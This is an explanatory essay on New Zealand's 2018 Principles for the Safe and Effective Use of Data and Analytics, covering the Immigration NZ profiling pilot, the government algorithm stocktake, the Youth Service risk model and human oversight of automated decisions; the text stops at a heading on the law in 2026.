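# New Zealand's 2018 Principles for the Safe and Effective Use of Data and Analytics

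## Why two New Zealand officials wrote the Principles in 2018

The *Principles for the Safe and Effective Use of Data and Analytics* (2018), by Stats NZ and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, are six short guidelines for New Zealand government agencies that use data and computer analysis to make decisions. Liz MacPherson, the Government Chief Data Steward, and John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, released them jointly in May 2018. Under the Principles, an agency should deliver clear public benefit, ensure its data is fit for purpose, focus on people, maintain transparency, understand the limitations of its analysis and retain human oversight. Later that year, officials used the Principles to review 14 agencies, and in 2020 the government drew on them for a voluntary Algorithm Charter.

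### The two offices

MacPherson had run Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, since 2013. In 2017 the State Services Commissioner, who oversaw the public service, created the role of Government Chief Data Steward and gave it to her as Stats NZ's chief executive. She was to write a data strategy, supply guidance and tools, and build public trust in how the government used data about people. But she had few powers, and each agency's chief executive stayed responsible for that agency's own data. *Data leadership*, a report by Parliament's auditors at the Office of the Auditor-General, found that many of the public servants they interviewed were confused about the role.

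In *Strengthening Data Leadership Across Government to Enable More Effective Public Services*, the Minister of Statistics argued that the system would not change unless the Data Steward could set mandatory standards. A Cabinet committee granted that power on 4 September 2018, about four months after the Principles came out, but the first standards planned were for how agencies record names, street addresses and locations. The minister also proposed to exempt the Police from the power for the time being.

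Edwards was independent of the executive, and ministers could not direct his investigations. His office had 35 staff and spent about NZ$5.2 million a year. It investigated complaints under the Privacy Act 1993, advised on policy and commented on bills, but it could rarely compel anyone to act. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes a government employee who opened a neighbour's file 73 times over three years. The office concluded that the agency had interfered with the neighbour's privacy. The agency refused to apologise or pay, so the office closed the case and gave the neighbour a certificate to take to a tribunal. The office could not issue compliance notices, which order an organisation to do something or stop doing it, until a new Privacy Act took effect in December 2020. Edwards told RNZ (2020), the public broadcaster, that until then he had no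 effective ability to enforce the law.

The 1993 Act also did little to address automated decisions. Edwards (2018), in *Panel Presentation by the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards*, called this a gap in the legislation and said he had asked Parliament to add a principle on automated decisions to the bill it was then considering. In the meantime, neither official could issue much more than guidance.

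### The terms

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) defines an algorithm as a procedure or formula for solving a problem or carrying out a task. That covers nearly everything a computer does, so the report sorts government algorithms by their effect on people. An operational algorithm is an analytical process that makes, or materially informs, decisions with a significant effect on individuals or groups. A business rule is a simple rule that people write and a computer applies with little discretion, such as calculating weekly pay from hours and pay rates. The report puts tools for research and policy development in a separate category because they have no direct effect on anyone.

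Immigration New Zealand, the agency that handles visas and deportations, uses both a business rule and an operational algorithm. The business rule automatically grants interim visas to people whose applications are pending. Another system assigns each visa applicant a risk level, which determines how much checking an immigration officer does. Officials counted this system as an operational algorithm even though the officer makes the final decision.

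Predictive risk modelling uses past data to estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as reoffending or long-term unemployment. Edwards said in his *Privacy Commissioner's Keynote Speech* (2018) that New Zealand's government analysts seemed to be the only people in the world who used the term.

### A review already under way

The Principles grew out of a review by Stats NZ and Edwards's office of predictive risk modelling across government. The two offices wanted guidance for evaluating the models that agencies proposed to build. Edwards said the aims were to work out how the Privacy Act's principles apply to data analytics, prevent badly built models that could compound bad outcomes, and promote good practice.

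Much of what worried Edwards had happened abroad. He cited COMPAS, a commercial American program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge had relied on a COMPAS score in sentencing a man, and the state's Supreme Court ruled against the man after his lawyer asked to examine the formula. Edwards also distrusted headline accuracy figures. He told a privacy forum on 9 May 2018 that a model that is right 99.5 percent of the time would still get 600 people wrong if applied to New Zealand's 120,000 registered unemployed, and that those errors might fall mostly on one group. He did not want agencies to abandon such tools, and noted that the national breast screening programme worked with a predictive success rate of 85 percent. How much error to tolerate should depend on what happens to the people the model gets wrong.

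There was less evidence of harm in New Zealand. His office had looked into two reported cases, one at the state accident insurer and one at the ministry that includes Immigration New Zealand, and concluded that neither system worked as people had feared. The immigration case still became a national controversy.

### The overstayer spreadsheet

On 5 April 2018 RNZ reported that Immigration New Zealand had been modelling data on overstayers, people who remain in the country without a valid visa. It used data including age, gender and ethnicity to find out which groups most often left hospital bills unpaid or committed crimes. Staff could then move to deport people in those groups sooner, instead of prosecuting them or letting them reapply for visas. A compliance manager, Alistair Murray, described the work as predicting "how someone is most likely to behave based on how their predecessors have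 behaved", which is nearly the definition of predictive risk modelling. The immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, learned of the programme from RNZ.

Melino Maka of the Tongan Advisory Council called the pilot racist and feared that it would single out Pacific people. The agency denied racial profiling. It told RNZ for *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018) that warranted officers made every deportation decision and that anyone who received a deportation notice could appeal. It also confirmed that the modelling had already led to some "high priority" deportations. Edwards said the tool might prove less biased than human officers, but that he did not yet know enough about it to judge.

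Lees-Galloway suspended the pilot on 9 April. He insisted, based on the agency's assurance, that staff had used neither race nor nationality. The criteria were age, gender, the number of past visa applications, any fraud in them and any criminal activity. In RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), he also said the tool was only a spreadsheet that staff filled in to rank people, not a sophisticated algorithm.

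Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, replied the next day on the blog StatsChat. In *The Immigration NZ model*, Lumley (2018) accepted that everyone on the list was already liable to deportation, and that a model might choose among them better than an individual officer would. But the model would have to be well built and, ideally, audited. The spreadsheet just added up points across categories, with little attempt to weight them by expert knowledge or by fitting them to data. "That's not a defence; it's an indictment," he wrote of the minister's remark. Lumley had the stronger argument, because a ranking's simplicity doesn't make its consequences any less serious for the people near the top. The definition that officials adopted later that year also classes an algorithm as operational based on its effect on people, not its sophistication.

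Whether ethnicity counted is harder to settle. Lumley noted that the released spreadsheet had no entry for country of origin, although the agency had at first clearly said it used one. Either the first statement was wrong or someone had changed the spreadsheet. In July, RNZ obtained internal documents under the Official Information Act and reported on them in *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018). One of two pilots had targeted Indian students. Separately, a compliance team had used a points matrix at its weekly meetings, and one criterion was whether the suspect was Indian.

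Edwards's office found no evidence of racial profiling or any other cause for concern. According to Immigration New Zealand, this finding was about "the analytical tool under discussion", and it does not settle concerns about the matrix. Discrimination law was of limited help anyway, because section 392 of the Immigration Act 2009 restricts how far the Human Rights Act applies to immigration decisions. By 6 July the agency had scrapped both the pilot and the spreadsheet.

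Accounts differ on when the work began. RNZ first reported that the pilot was 18 months old, which suggests it began in late 2016. The agency later told RNZ that it had developed the spreadsheet in 2016, which fits that report, using a "High-Harm" model it had introduced in July 2014. But its parent ministry said in a submission to the 2018 review that the model came from a three-month project that started in 2015.

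The Privacy Commissioner's office called the episode "one of the reasons" for the Principles, which had earlier origins. On 6 April, a day after the story broke, Edwards said in RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018) that his office was already researching predictive risk modelling across the public sector but had not known about this pilot, which used that kind of tool. Nobody in government kept a list of such tools where his office might have found it.

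### MacPherson's argument

MacPherson argued for rules mostly on grounds of trust. In Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018), a briefing to ministers that she signed with Colin MacDonald, the Government Chief Digital Officer, she said algorithms have "tremendous power to improve lives" because they can replace subjective viewpoints with evidence. But government holds the data on behalf of New Zealanders, and she argued that agencies must work openly to keep the public's confidence as they make more use of it. In a 2018 survey for Edwards's office, 62 percent of New Zealanders said they trusted government organisations with their personal information, already down nine points from 2014.

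She returned to the theme on 27 September 2018 in a talk titled "We can, but should we?" at the Data Summit, a Stats NZ conference. The notes Ecclestone (2019) took for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, published in *Statistics NZ*, give the gist of the talk rather than her full wording. She told the audience that there is a person, a family or a business behind every data point. She said government has to keep adjusting the balance between innovation and protection, and has to bring the communities it collects data from into the conversation. She also asked whose ethics "data ethics" refers to, given several Western schools of thought and the Crown's relationship with Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi. She closed with a Māori saying to the effect that people who put their data together can improve the wellbeing of the nation. Her argument for restraint was also an argument for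 using more data, since the benefits she described depend on people's willingness to keep sharing it.

### From draft to review in May 2018

Four ministers met on 7 May to discuss a common approach to data and digital issues, including the growing use of algorithms. Two days later, Edwards read out the six principles at the privacy forum and said they were still under development. His working version was worded more strictly than the published one, because it said data projects should go ahead only where they met the six conditions. The published text, dated only by month, describes the Principles as support for safe practice and a basis for further guidance.

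By 14 May MacPherson and MacDonald had wording they could attach to their briefing. They told ministers that the government had no central record of its algorithms or the decisions they supported, and proposed a stocktake based on the Principles. The ministers announced it on 23 May. In *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake*, Curran and Shaw (2018) said the aim was to ensure transparency and fairness in decisions that affect citizens, and they expected the first stage to be complete by August. Stats NZ published the result, the Algorithm Assessment Report, on 25 October.

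### The design of the 2018 assessment

The assessment covered 14 agencies, including the tax department, the Police, the prison service, customs, the accident insurer and the ministries of health, education, justice and social development. The 14 also included Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs, so MacPherson and MacDonald, who led the assessment, were reviewing the agencies they ran.

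In June and July each agency answered the same questions, which Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018) reproduces with the replies. Officials asked for as complete an account as possible of operational algorithms, but only examples of business rules and research tools. For each operational algorithm, they asked what it did, who had designed it and what safeguards it had. They also asked about benefits and risks, any challenges to decisions that involved an algorithm, plans for machine learning, and whether the agency would welcome shared guidance or independent experts.

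The resulting report summarises what agencies said about themselves, so it is only as reliable as their submissions, some of which were inconsistent or incomplete. The accident insurer described most of its tools twice, and the descriptions do not match. It wrote in one that its customer portal already recommended support to injured people, and in the other that it still intended to add that feature. The ministry responsible for immigration disclosed the overstayer pilot under the question about challenges, writing that staff had completed only one part of the project and had used the spreadsheet in a testing phase. It did not mention the "high priority" deportations that Immigration New Zealand had confirmed to RNZ in April, or the matrix that scored suspects on whether they were Indian.

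## Public benefit, people, and the quality and limits of data

Four of the six principles require an agency to decide whether a use of data is justified, how to protect the people in the data, whether the data suits the task and how far to trust the results before it relies on an analysis. The principles overlap, and officials have sometimes classified the same problem under different principles. The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and funds social services, uses a model to pick out school leavers for extra help, and this model raises questions under all four.

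### The school-leaver model

The ministry built the model in 2012 for Youth Service NEET, a voluntary service for teenagers "not in employment, education or training". Community organisations run most of the service under contract and give each participant a coach. In a case study for the 2018 assessment, Stats NZ listed the main inputs as demographic information, whether the young person's parents had been on a benefit, school history (including achievement, truancy and the reason for leaving), and whether anyone had ever notified Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, of a concern about the young person. Repeated truancy or several notifications raised the score.

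The ministry sorted school leavers into four risk bands: high (the top 10 percent), medium (the next 10 percent), low (the next 20 percent) and very low (the remaining 60 percent). It referred everyone in the high, medium and low bands to local providers, who made contact and offered help. The ministry also used the rating to set how much it paid the provider. By 2018 more than 60,000 young people had accepted help, a third of them through the automated referrals. According to the case study, the service worked best for young people in the high band, who did better in education and wellbeing and spent less time on a benefit than people who did not use it.

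### Clear public benefit

The public benefit principle is about whether an agency should use the data at all. Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner wrote that agencies should consider the public benefits and be able to demonstrate them. Agencies should also take account of the views of everyone with a stake, and check that related policies and decisions are fair, free of bias and well grounded in law. They should build in te ao Māori, the Māori world view, through partnership under the Treaty of Waitangi.

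The 2018 assessment applied an easier test. Stats NZ found that every algorithm was part of a policy "intended to deliver some level of public benefit", though the executive summary called this "clear public benefit". Some agencies had specific evidence. The Ministry of Education's software for planning school bus routes cut the time needed to review a route from as much as four weeks to four hours, and saved NZ$20 million a year. After Customs refined its algorithms between 2014 and 2016, the volume of illicit drugs it seized in the mail rose by 245 percent, while it inspected 45 percent fewer legitimate consignments. But an agency could pass this test just by naming the policy's goal, even if the algorithm did nothing to achieve it.

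Agencies did worse on consultation, as none of the material they supplied mentioned seeking the views of the people an algorithm would affect. Stats NZ acknowledged that they might have consulted people while developing the wider policy. It accepted that agencies could not consult everyone about every algorithm, but recommended that they record stakeholders' views as they would for a significant change in policy or law. It also asked them to reflect the status of data about Māori as a taonga, or treasure.

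A tool's benefit depends partly on whether it works. In *Privacy 2020*, Edwards (2019) illustrated the public benefit principle with the London police's trial of facial recognition, which had a reported false positive rate of 98 percent. The police called that figure misleading because officers checked each match.

Better evidence on the school-leaver service was available than the 2018 case study used. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service*, a Treasury working paper (Dixon and Crichton, 2016), had compared participants with similar teenagers who did not take part. The Ministry of Social Development's *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025) summarises the results. The service increased the share of participants who stayed in education during the first year by up to 9 percentage points, and slightly raised the share who completed a level 2 school qualification.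 But it seemed to increase the share who later went on a benefit, and it did not improve participants' chances of having a job. Only the teenagers at highest risk appeared to benefit as intended. The case study reported the positive results for this group but omitted the other findings.

The ministry's 2025 evaluation is less favourable still. Its author, Marc de Boer, used linked government records to compare participants with a matched group. Over their first two years, participants spent three to four fewer weeks in work or study than the matched group. Those who started between 2013 and 2016 had spent 11 more weeks on a benefit after six years. The high band did no better than its matched group on time in work or study, and over the longer term it did worse:

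| Risk band (2013–2016 starters) | Weeks in work or study relative to matched group, after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1.5 (not statistically significant) | −4.9 | −8.0 |
| Medium | −2.4 (not statistically significant) | −6.8 | −10.0 |
| Low | −2.8 | −5.2 | −7.2 |
| Very low | −3.5 | −8.6 | −14.0 |

These figures do not prove that the service did harm. Matching can only balance characteristics that appear in the records, and most participants came through providers, who sought out teenagers with needs that the automated referrals might miss. If participants were already worse off in ways the records did not capture, the comparison would make the service look worse than it was. Some of the comparison group probably had help from elsewhere. De Boer recommended a randomised trial to settle the matter. People who started after 2016 did have slightly higher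 qualifications than their comparison group a year later.

Still, the principle requires agencies to be able to demonstrate a benefit, and after more than a decade the Ministry of Social Development has not shown that the service gets more young people into work or keeps them off benefits. Its *Youth Service NEET impact evaluation*, a short public summary, calls the effects mixed and does not mention the extra time on benefits.

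### Focus on people

An agency can use people's data for a good purpose and still treat those people badly. Under the principle on people, agencies should consider the privacy and ethical implications of any analysis of people's data, protect identifying details, secure the results and keep personal information only as long as necessary. The text also warns that combining several anonymous datasets can reveal who someone is.

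Edwards showed how easily that can happen with an example from Australia. In 2016 the health department there published the supposedly anonymous medical records of 2.9 million people. Vanessa Teague, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, looked for herself in the data. More than 17,000 women shared her year of birth. Adding the birth years of two of her children left 59 possible matches, of whom 23 lived in her state. Using the children's exact birthdays left only her own record.

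In New Zealand, the clearest case of a good aim pursued by bad means involved the Ministry of Social Development. In 2016 it began requiring the more than 2,300 charities and other groups it funded to hand over information about each client, with no way to opt out. Their services included counselling after sexual violence and support for people living with HIV. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Collection of NGO client data is excessive and disproportionate* (2017), the ministry wanted each client's name, date of birth, gender, main ethnicity, iwi (tribe) and number of dependents, and the youngest dependent's date of birth. From July 2017 the ministry would not pay for a service unless the provider could link it to an identifiable person.

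In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into MSD Collection of Client-Level Data from NGOs*, Edwards agreed that it was important for the government to check whether the programmes it funded worked. But he concluded that the policy, as implemented, was inconsistent with the principles of the Privacy Act. The ministry had not clearly explained why it needed to identify individuals, and charities told his office that the ministry could not say definitively who would receive the information or which future uses it would rule out. He suggested that Stats NZ could collect the data instead and give the ministry anonymous analysis.

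He also argued that the policy could defeat its own purpose. Some people might stay away from services they needed, and others might give false details. Charities might help reluctant clients without recording them, and lose funding as a result. Those clients would then be missing from the data the government used to make policy. Collecting data intrusively, without enough focus on people, can therefore make the data worse.

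The government suspended the requirement on 24 May 2017 until it had a new policy on protecting and using data. A year later, it planned to invite more than 1,500 groups to help work out how to use personal information in social services, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner welcomes shift in MSD policy* (2018). The Social Investment Agency, which analysed data on social programmes for the government, held workshops around the country between May and August. In the 2018 assessment, Stats NZ presented the workshops, which came out of a dispute over a failure to consult people, as an example of good practice.

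The school-leaver model handles personal information more carefully in some respects. The Ministry of Social Development's *How our Youth Service for NEET works* explains that providers receive only a teenager's contact details and rating, not the school, benefit or child-protection records behind it. Teenagers can decline the offer or leave the service later, but the ministry links their records and calculates their score before a provider calls to ask whether they want to take part. Neither this explainer nor the 2018 case study gives a retention period for the scores of people who decline or whom the ministry never refers.

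### Data fit for purpose

This principle mainly concerns the data used in an analysis. Decision-makers should know how staff collected the data and how accurate, precise, consistent and complete it is, and they should take special care when reusing data collected for another purpose. The requirement also applies to the models that interpret the data, so this principle overlaps with the one on limitations.

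Bias in historical records could come under either the principle that data should be fit for purpose or the one on understanding its limitations. Edwards dealt with it under fitness for purpose in 2019. He noted that American police had watched black neighbourhoods more closely, so black people were more likely to be arrested for a given crime, and a model that reproduces those records will reproduce the discrimination. Stats NZ dealt with biased data under limitations in the 2018 assessment. Both choices are defensible, because an agency can check whether its records reflect past discrimination before it builds a model, but has to run the model to find out whom it gets wrong.

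The assessment barely addresses whether agencies' data was good enough. Stats NZ covered fitness for purpose and focus on people in a single paragraph, and said it had not comprehensively assessed how agencies collect, store, use and protect personal information. It reported "pockets of excellence" and room for more formal and consistent procedures.

A fuller assessment might have examined the school-leaver model's use of child-protection data. People notify Oranga Tamariki because they are worried about a child, not to help forecast who will need a benefit, and a notification does not establish that anything was wrong. Oranga Tamariki received 158,900 referrals in 2017 and concluded that 33,000 children and young people needed further help. A notification could therefore raise a teenager's score even if Oranga Tamariki had decided that no further help was needed. The records may still improve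 the forecast, since even an unfounded notification can be a sign of difficulty at home. But the published facts do not show by how much, or whether a narrower measure, such as confirmed cases, would have worked as well. According to the ministry's 2025 evaluation, the child-protection data was no longer available for the model from 2025.

The model estimates a young person's reliance on a main benefit, although the 2018 case study described the outcome as long-term unemployment. The 2025 evaluation describes the target as more than three months on a main benefit before turning 19. The ministry used this as a stand-in for being out of work and education because it did not hold data on either. But the two groups differ, because New Zealand's main benefits also cover people who are ill, disabled or raising children alone, while a teenager who has no job but lives on a parent's income may never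 claim one. The model might therefore be better at predicting who will cost the benefit system money than at finding everyone who needs help with work or study.

### Understanding the limitations

Even with good data, a model will be wrong about some people. Under this principle, decision-makers should know how well an analysis can predict or describe an outcome, and for which groups it is less accurate. Agencies are also expected to check regularly for bias and over-reliance on correlations, and to use the results to improve their systems.

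In July 2018 Edwards returned to his point about headline accuracy figures, using rounder numbers. If an agency uses a system that is 98 percent accurate, which he called a dream result, to decide whether 100,000 people are eligible for a benefit, it will be wrong about 2,000 of them.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show who those 2,000 people are or which way the errors go. Edwards cited research by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab on software that identifies people's gender from photographs. The software was wrong for less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. An average across everyone would have hidden most of that gap. He also warned that a formula can be equally accurate for every racial group and still discriminate if the groups start from unequal positions in the data.

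In the 2018 assessment, only a minority of agencies described a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and few reported regularly reviewing algorithms already in use. Knowledge of a model's flaws might therefore depend on who held a particular job, and might not reach the people making decisions. Researchers at the University of Otago (2019) recommended that agencies regularly assess the accuracy of their algorithms and publish the results.

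The Ministry of Social Development's explainer gives the school-leaver model a "lift" of 3.22 for the top 10 percent, a measure of how much better the model does than picking people at random. On the usual definition, this means the highest-scoring tenth of school leavers contains 3.22 times as many of the people the ministry is looking for as a random tenth would. A random tenth would contain 10 percent of them, so the model's top tenth contains about 32 percent, and the other two-thirds have lower scores.

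For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 school leavers went on to spend a long time on a benefit, a random 1,000 would include about 200 of them, and the model's top 1,000 would include 644. If the ministry referred that top 1,000, it would refer 356 teenagers who were not heading for a long time on a benefit and miss 1,356 who were. The figure of 2,000 is invented because the explainer does not give the real share. Without that share, nobody outside the ministry can work out how many referrals are mistaken.

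A mistaken referral leads only to a phone call offering help that the teenager can turn down, which is much less serious than wrongly refusing someone a benefit. A teenager the model misses may be worse off, although providers also find people through schools and young people can refer themselves. The model is therefore easier to defend than most tools with similar accuracy, provided the service does no harm.

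The ministry has also acted on evidence about the service's limits, as the principle requires. It dropped the very low band from the service in 2016. After further changes in 2020, it limited automatic referrals to the high band, because it did not consider the service effective for other school leavers.

The case study and the explainer do not say whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. This is an obvious question because Stats NZ noted that young Māori and Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent) were particularly represented among young people out of work and study. Its description of the prison service's model for predicting reoffending states that ethnicity is not a variable, but the school-leaver case study lists only "demographic information". De Boer compared results by ethnicity and found no large or consistent differences, but he was measuring the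 effect of the service, not the accuracy of the scores.

### No threshold and no order of priority

The Principles do not define how much benefit counts as "clear" or specify who must be convinced of it. They also include no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. Child-protection records, for example, may make the school-leaver model more accurate, which would help the ministry find teenagers who need support. But this would also mean using a sensitive part of a young person's history for a purpose nobody had in mind when it was recorded. An agency could cite the Principles to justify either keeping the records or dropping them.

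The Principles say they "will underpin the development of guidance", and Edwards called them the first step towards detailed guidelines for agencies. That is a fair answer to the criticism that they set no threshold, because the same document had to cover school buses and prison sentences, and no single number for benefit or error would suit both.

The Principles are weaker on conflicts. Edwards had already used a workable rule in the 2017 dispute over client data, when he accepted the ministry's aim but told it to look for less intrusive ways to achieve it. The Principles require a solid grounding in law, so the Privacy Act's limits on collecting personal information still applied, but the Principles contain no instruction for agencies to compare an algorithm with the alternatives.

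The Ministry of Social Development was already developing more detailed guidance, its Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework, which requires staff who propose a new use of client data to set out the risks and how they will reduce them. Stats NZ went further in the 2018 assessment and suggested that agencies could prepare something like the regulatory impact assessments they already publish for new regulations. Those assessments set out the benefits of the preferred option and explain why officials rejected the others, so an agency would have to justify the algorithm as well as the policy it served.

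## Transparency and human oversight

The two remaining principles, on transparency and human oversight, cover what agencies should tell the public and what role humans should play in decisions. Even when an agency is satisfied that an algorithm is worth using, people may be unable to find out why an official refused them a visa or why money was deducted from their wages.

### What agencies should tell people

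Under the transparency principle, New Zealanders should know what data the government holds about them, how agencies keep it secure, who has access to it and how it is used. Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner wrote that agencies should also document their data use and analysis well, and use clear, simple language when they explain a decision and the analysis behind it.

The principle also calls for consultation with stakeholders and with Māori as partners. It links this to two Māori values: manaakitanga, which the text explains as mutual respect among data users, and kaitiakitanga, a responsibility to the communities the data comes from.

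A web page can meet the duty to document a system, but someone disputing a decision needs to know what happened in their own case. The 2018 assessment looked only at web pages. Stats NZ found that three-quarters of the 14 agencies described their operational algorithms online, some in plain English or infographics and others in largely technical documents. Agencies gave the information little prominence, and readers needed a fairly precise idea of what they were looking for to find it, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who does not know that an algorithm was used in their case.

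Four years later, a keyword search of Immigration New Zealand's website found no such description, according to RNZ's *Visa application software needs clear oversight* (2022).

Stats NZ recommended that agencies review what they publish. It also suggested a common framework for releasing more technical detail, including computer code and the role each algorithm plays in a decision. Private suppliers could limit what agencies release. Ten of the 14 agencies built their algorithms with both their own staff and outside experts, and Stats NZ said the government needed to consider how far companies could withhold information to protect their commercial interests.

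Stats NZ made an exception for algorithms related to security or justice, where it might be better to describe how the algorithm influenced decision-makers than to give details of the algorithm itself. The exception makes sense for Customs, because smugglers who knew its targeting rules could work around them, but less sense for the prison service's model for predicting reoffending. Stats NZ published a list of that model's inputs, including age at first offence and the number of previous prison sentences, and prisoners can't change their criminal records by reading it. A better test than whether the agency works in security or justice is whether disclosure would help people evade a check.

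### What human oversight requires

Under the oversight principle, analysis should inform human decisions and "never entirely replace human oversight". Significant decisions based on data should involve human judgement, and agencies should regularly review automated processes to check that they are still fit for purpose. Agencies should also disclose decisions that affect people and rely on analysis or automation, and give those people a way to seek a review.

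A system can meet some of these demands and fail others. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), an American report on AI in public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, describes oversight as actual power to monitor, change, suspend or stop a system. An agency could have that power and still let software decide thousands of cases without anyone looking at them. The Principles allow this for minor decisions but do not define which decisions are "significant".

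In the assessment, Stats NZ added that the extent of oversight may depend on how significant the decision is and on "other safeguards in place". The Principles do not mention other safeguards as a substitute for human judgement.

### Visas and passports

In 2018, Immigration New Zealand was handling more than 800,000 visa applications a year. Its triage software rated temporary visa applications against a set of risk rules to determine how closely officers checked each applicant. One rule gave a high rating to anyone without a recognised travel document. An officer still decided every application, so the system met the principles' requirement for human judgement.

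But the assessment's appendix goes too far in stating that the risk level "has no relationship with decision-making". Officers who check one group of applicants more closely than another will probably find more reasons to refuse them, even if both groups are equally honest. Officers may also read a high rating as a warning. Colin Gavaghan, a professor at the University of Otago, told RNZ that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when the decision is theirs.

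Immigration New Zealand has since planned to make some visa decisions without officers. In 2022 new rules allowed electronic systems to grant visitor visas and to grant or refuse interim visas. The agency said it would not use those powers, and a manager there told RNZ that nothing allowed it to decline a visa application automatically. By March 2025 it was planning automated approvals from about 2027, with staff still making every refusal, according to RNZ's *INZ introducing automated decision-making in $336m overhaul* (2025). It intended to write a standard first and compare automated decisions with human ones for a period.

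*Accredited employer work visa*, a paper from the agency's parent ministry, MBIE, describes an approach in which the potential for automatic approval of this visa increases as immigration risk falls. A risk assessment could then determine whether an officer looks at an application at all, as well as how closely.

Passport processing already combined automated decisions with human review in 2018. The Department of Internal Affairs ran about 140 checks on each application, including automated facial recognition, and the system approved about 40 percent of renewals automatically. Staff handled any application that contained errors or met a risk threshold.

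Approving passport renewals automatically is reasonable, since people who get the passport they asked for have nothing to appeal. The risk to applicants comes from referrals to staff. If facial recognition failed more often for some groups, those people could wait longer for a passport even though no one had refused them. Regular review is therefore more useful than having a person decide every renewal.

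### Automatic deductions

Automation is harder to justify when an agency takes something away. In 2018 Inland Revenue, the tax department, could automatically deduct money through a person's bank or employer to cover obligations such as child support. It first gave the person a chance to settle the debt on their own terms. After the deduction, it notified the person, who could discuss the action or have it reviewed.

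The Ministry of Justice was also moving toward automated decisions about unpaid court fines. Since 2016 its software had produced a daily list of people eligible for an attachment order, which instructs an employer or the benefits office to put part of someone's income toward the fine. A collections officer made the final decision. The Courts Matters Bill, then before Parliament, would allow an electronic system to issue the orders without an officer, as long as people could ask for a review.

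Stats NZ found that no agency had described a significant negative decision, or one affecting a person's entitlements, freedom or access to a service, "made automatically and without human oversight". That overall finding is hard to reconcile with the report's list, two pages later, of automated decisions with a significant impact on individuals, which includes Inland Revenue's deductions and the proposed court orders.

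It defended both as having a clear basis in law. Legislation allowed but did not require the agencies to use automated systems, and Parliament's scrutiny made the arrangements public. People could also ask for a review.

The court orders were still a proposal, so they do not contradict the finding. Inland Revenue's deductions do contradict it, unless a right to a later review counts as human oversight. Even if it counts, the Principles also require human judgement in significant decisions, and a review that happens only on request does not provide it. A person who misses the notice may never deal with an official. Parliament's approval makes the power legitimate, but it is not evidence that a particular deduction is correct. Inland Revenue's advance warning is the better safeguard because people can object before they lose any money.

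The assessment also covered a plan, then before Parliament, for Inland Revenue to work out many people's tax automatically and send them either a refund or a notice of tax owing. Stats NZ presented this as a case study on "automatic refunds" and left it off its list of significant automated decisions, although a tax bill is not a decision in the taxpayer's favour.

### The case for keeping a person involved

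Stats NZ conceded that human decisions may be no better than automated ones. According to the assessment's case study on reoffending, even simple checklists of risk factors "invariably outperform" the judgement of trained experts and experienced prison staff in predicting future crimes. Stats NZ still thought it reasonable to expect a real person to exercise judgement when an algorithm is material to a decision that significantly affects someone's life. It argued that having "humans in the loop" gives the public a more familiar form of transparency and personal accountability.

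Familiarity is a weak reason for human oversight, because it will fade as people get used to automated services. Accountability is a stronger reason, but it does not require a person in every case. *Automated decision-making*, a public guide from Work and Income, the Ministry of Social Development's benefits service, names the senior manager responsible for dealing with problems in the service's automated decisions. People who disagree with one of these decisions can phone and speak to someone.

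A better argument for human oversight is that a person can take account of a fact the system's designers did not anticipate, which matters even if the software is more accurate on average. According to the assessment, case managers at the Ministry of Social Development could depart from its automated rules when someone's circumstances fell outside them, for example in an application for hardship assistance. Aaron Martin, an immigration lawyer, told RNZ in 2022 that automation leaves applicants little or no chance to persuade anyone.

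This argument supports human involvement only where officials have the time, information and authority to disagree with the software. If they simply approve its recommendations, they take responsibility for decisions they did not really make. It also suggests dividing the work between software and staff. The prison service used its reoffending score alongside the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists, and the score could influence a prisoner's security classification or release on parole. If the checklists do predict better, staff who adjust the estimate may make it worse. But people must still decide how much risk to accept in releasing someone, because that is not a matter of prediction.

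Stats NZ let agencies decide the balance and recommended that they consider formal policies on it. Most agencies expected to develop algorithms that relied on AI.

### Edwards's proposal for a binding rule

The principle that Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, asked Parliament to add to the Privacy Bill would have put some of these protections in law. He wrote in his submission of 31 May 2018 that it would limit the harm from automated decisions and require "algorithmic transparency in appropriate cases". By this he meant that people could see a tool's inputs and how it reached decisions, or that an agency could explain its rules and calculations if someone challenged them.

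Existing law offered only partial protection. Under the Official Information Act, people could ask for the reasons behind a government decision and the internal rules that affected it. The Privacy Act regulated information matching, in which agencies compare their records to find discrepancies. An agency had to tell people about a discrepancy and let them challenge any planned action. Edwards's submission described these matching controls as the most comprehensive existing controls on automated decisions, but they did not apply to private companies, and the bill would phase them out for government.

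For a model he looked to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect that month. He picked out three of its articles:

- Article 13 requires an organisation to tell people, when it collects their information, that it uses automated decision-making, and to explain the logic.
- Article 21 lets people object to certain automated processing. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests.
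- Article 22 gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions, including for consent and for decisions authorised by law with suitable safeguards, and it provides for human intervention and a right to contest the decision.

Adopting Article 22 would mainly have given people rights they could enforce, since the Principles gave them none. It would not have settled all the New Zealand cases. Read literally, it would not cover visa triage, because an officer made each decision. Inland Revenue's deductions might have qualified for the exception for decisions authorised by law, and Stats NZ defended them on similar grounds.

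Edwards accepted that the form of the reform was open to debate, and he did not offer a finished text. But he told a forum in July 2018 that agencies should not be able to "hide behind machines", whatever Parliament chose.

### The law in 2026

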